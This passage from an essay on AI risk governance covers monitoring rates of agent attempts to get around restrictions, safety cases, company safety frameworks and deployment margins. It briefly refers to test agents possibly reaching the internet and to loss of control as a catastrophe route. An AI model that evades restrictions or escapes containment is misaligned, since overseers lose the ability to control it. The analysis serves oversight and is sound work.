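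An AI developer could assume that one agent run in 10,000 will try to get around a restriction, and show that its other safeguards would keep the risk acceptable at that rate. If monitoring then showed a higher rate, the developer would stop the release. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 independent runs without an attempt. Drouin and colleagues warn that monitoring is effective only if people can quantify performance and the limit is realistic for the amount of data they will have.

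Staged deployment should begin with use inside the company. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know much less about decisions on internal use than about public releases. A plan that starts when the first customer gets access would not have covered OpenAI's July tests.

### Safety cases that record doubts

A safety case could bring these measures together by setting out why the developer thinks its system is safe enough. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case can't rule out unknown risks. The method was designed for mature technologies and is less useful when the risks are numerous or hard to model, so it might create a false sense of safety.

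In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) are more optimistic about safety cases but criticise how AI researchers have used them. Engineers normally start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system is retired. Most proposals for frontier AI instead try to justify deployment after the developer has built the model. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only part of the evidence.

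This weakens the usual argument for adopting safety cases, that other industries have used them successfully. UK nuclear engineers have used them since 1965. But as Feakins and colleagues argue, that record supports AI safety cases only if developers also adopt the methods that go with them. Even then, the nuclear record would be indirect evidence, because nuclear engineers knew what each part of a reactor was for.

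A badly made safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made. One warning sign is a broad claim without an argument behind it. Feakins and colleagues cite a published example that goes straight from test results to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. An argument would have had to explain why the tests were enough to show this, and readers could then have checked the explanation for gaps.

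Some AI researchers have suggested reviewing a "risk case", which sets out the dangers, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Risk cases could still be useful for AI, because an outside team assigned to argue against deployment might well find omissions that the developer has little incentive to look for.

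A developer could get some of the same benefit by recording doubts in the safety case itself. For example, next to the claim that test agents can't reach the internet, it could write that nobody has checked every internal service the agents share. It would also name a person to do the check, a deadline, and the tests that must wait until the check is done. A list of doubts won't include a hazard nobody has thought of, but people could have written down and checked several of the assumptions that failed in July.

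### What have AI companies committed to?

Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI companies often leave safety margins out of their policies. The 2025 policies they examined rely mainly on capability thresholds. Meta's thresholds lead to decisions such as not releasing a model, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's trigger specific safety and security measures. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also begun to use safety cases, but only for some risks.

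*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, adapted mainly from other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. A company that hasn't defined this can't apply the break-even test, because it has no threshold to compare with its estimate.

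These scores have limitations. The researchers work at SaferAI, and three of them had helped develop the framework they used as their standard. They judged written commitments, and a company might do more or less than it has promised. Companies also revise these policies, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

The scores still suggest that companies could do better without new research. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 companies for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

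Many policies also let companies avoid hard decisions. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and it's unclear who makes the final decision. The law may encourage this vagueness. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own policy, though it isn't clear what counts as a violation. A company that promises a specific margin gives regulators something definite to enforce, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less.

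Companies that judge each kind of risk separately can also miss the total. Suppose a system has a 1.5% annual risk of causing a catastrophe through each of three independent routes: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Each risk is below a 2% limit, but the combined risk is about 4.4%. Ziosi and colleagues report that company policies often don't explain how to judge the total. Very different harms are hard to add up, but that is a weak reason for not judging the total when all three could kill large numbers of people.

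### Are margins arbitrary, or too expensive?

A margin rule can be useful even if its exact value is partly a matter of judgement, as with speed limits. No calculation shows whether the right margin ratio for an AI system is 2 or 4, so critics can fairly call the choice arbitrary. But it matters more that the same ratio applies to everyone and that nobody picks it after seeing the result. In US aviation, the regulator, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and an AI regulator could do the same. For systems far from the limit, any reasonable margin would lead to the same decision.

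Adding a margin to an already pessimistic estimate can also count the same caution twice. Suppose the modelled 1% assumes that attackers always defeat the safeguards, when the safeguards actually stop 60% of them, so a realistic estimate would be 0.4%. With a margin ratio of 2, the realistic estimate gives an adjusted risk of 1.2% and the system would pass, but the pessimistic one gives 3%.

The NRC's approach would also work for AI. When an operator claims that a result above the limit is too pessimistic, Drouin and colleagues expect it to identify the pessimistic parts and replace them with a more realistic analysis. An AI developer should do the same, then apply the full margin to the new figure. It should not drop the margin because it was cautious elsewhere, since caution about known attackers does not cover a missing pathway.

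The incentive to produce a low modelled figure is harder to deal with. At a margin ratio of 4, adding a pathway with a 0.2% risk raises the adjusted total by one percentage point, even though finding it should leave less risk unaccounted for. A fixed allowance for unknown pathways would weaken the incentive to omit it, because adding it would raise the total by only 0.2 points. Developers would still gain something by leaving it out, so outsiders need to check which pathways the model covers as well as its arithmetic.

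When a system would have been safe, caution deprives people of its benefits. The NRC expects an operator proposing a change that increases risk to describe benefits in proportion to the increase. For AI, those benefits might include new medicines, or software that helps defenders fix security flaws before attackers find them. A regulator that considers only the risk of deployment will reject some systems that would have done more good than harm.

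Suppose a year of deployment is worth $10 billion to society and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. Deployment then breaks even at an annual risk of 2%. If the true risk is 1%, the expected loss is $5 billion, so refusing to deploy gives up an expected net gain of $5 billion a year. If the true risk is 2.5%, the expected loss is $12.5 billion, so deploying has an expected net loss of $2.5 billion a year. A developer that considers the two risks equally likely would expect a net gain of $1.25 billion from deploying at once.

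The developer could do better by investigating first. If three months of work would reveal whether the risk was 1% or 2.5%, the developer could deploy for the other nine months if it was 1% and not at all if it was 2.5%. The expected gain over the year would be half of $3.75 billion, or about $1.9 billion. Ignoring the cost of the work, investigating is better than deploying immediately in this example if it takes less than six months.

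A real investigation might not find the missing pathway, which would make waiting less valuable. But the calculation also treats a catastrophe as a financial loss that later benefits could offset. That is reasonable for a large ransomware attack, but not for a disaster that kills millions of people or is irreversible. The people harmed may also not share in the benefits or have any say in the decision.
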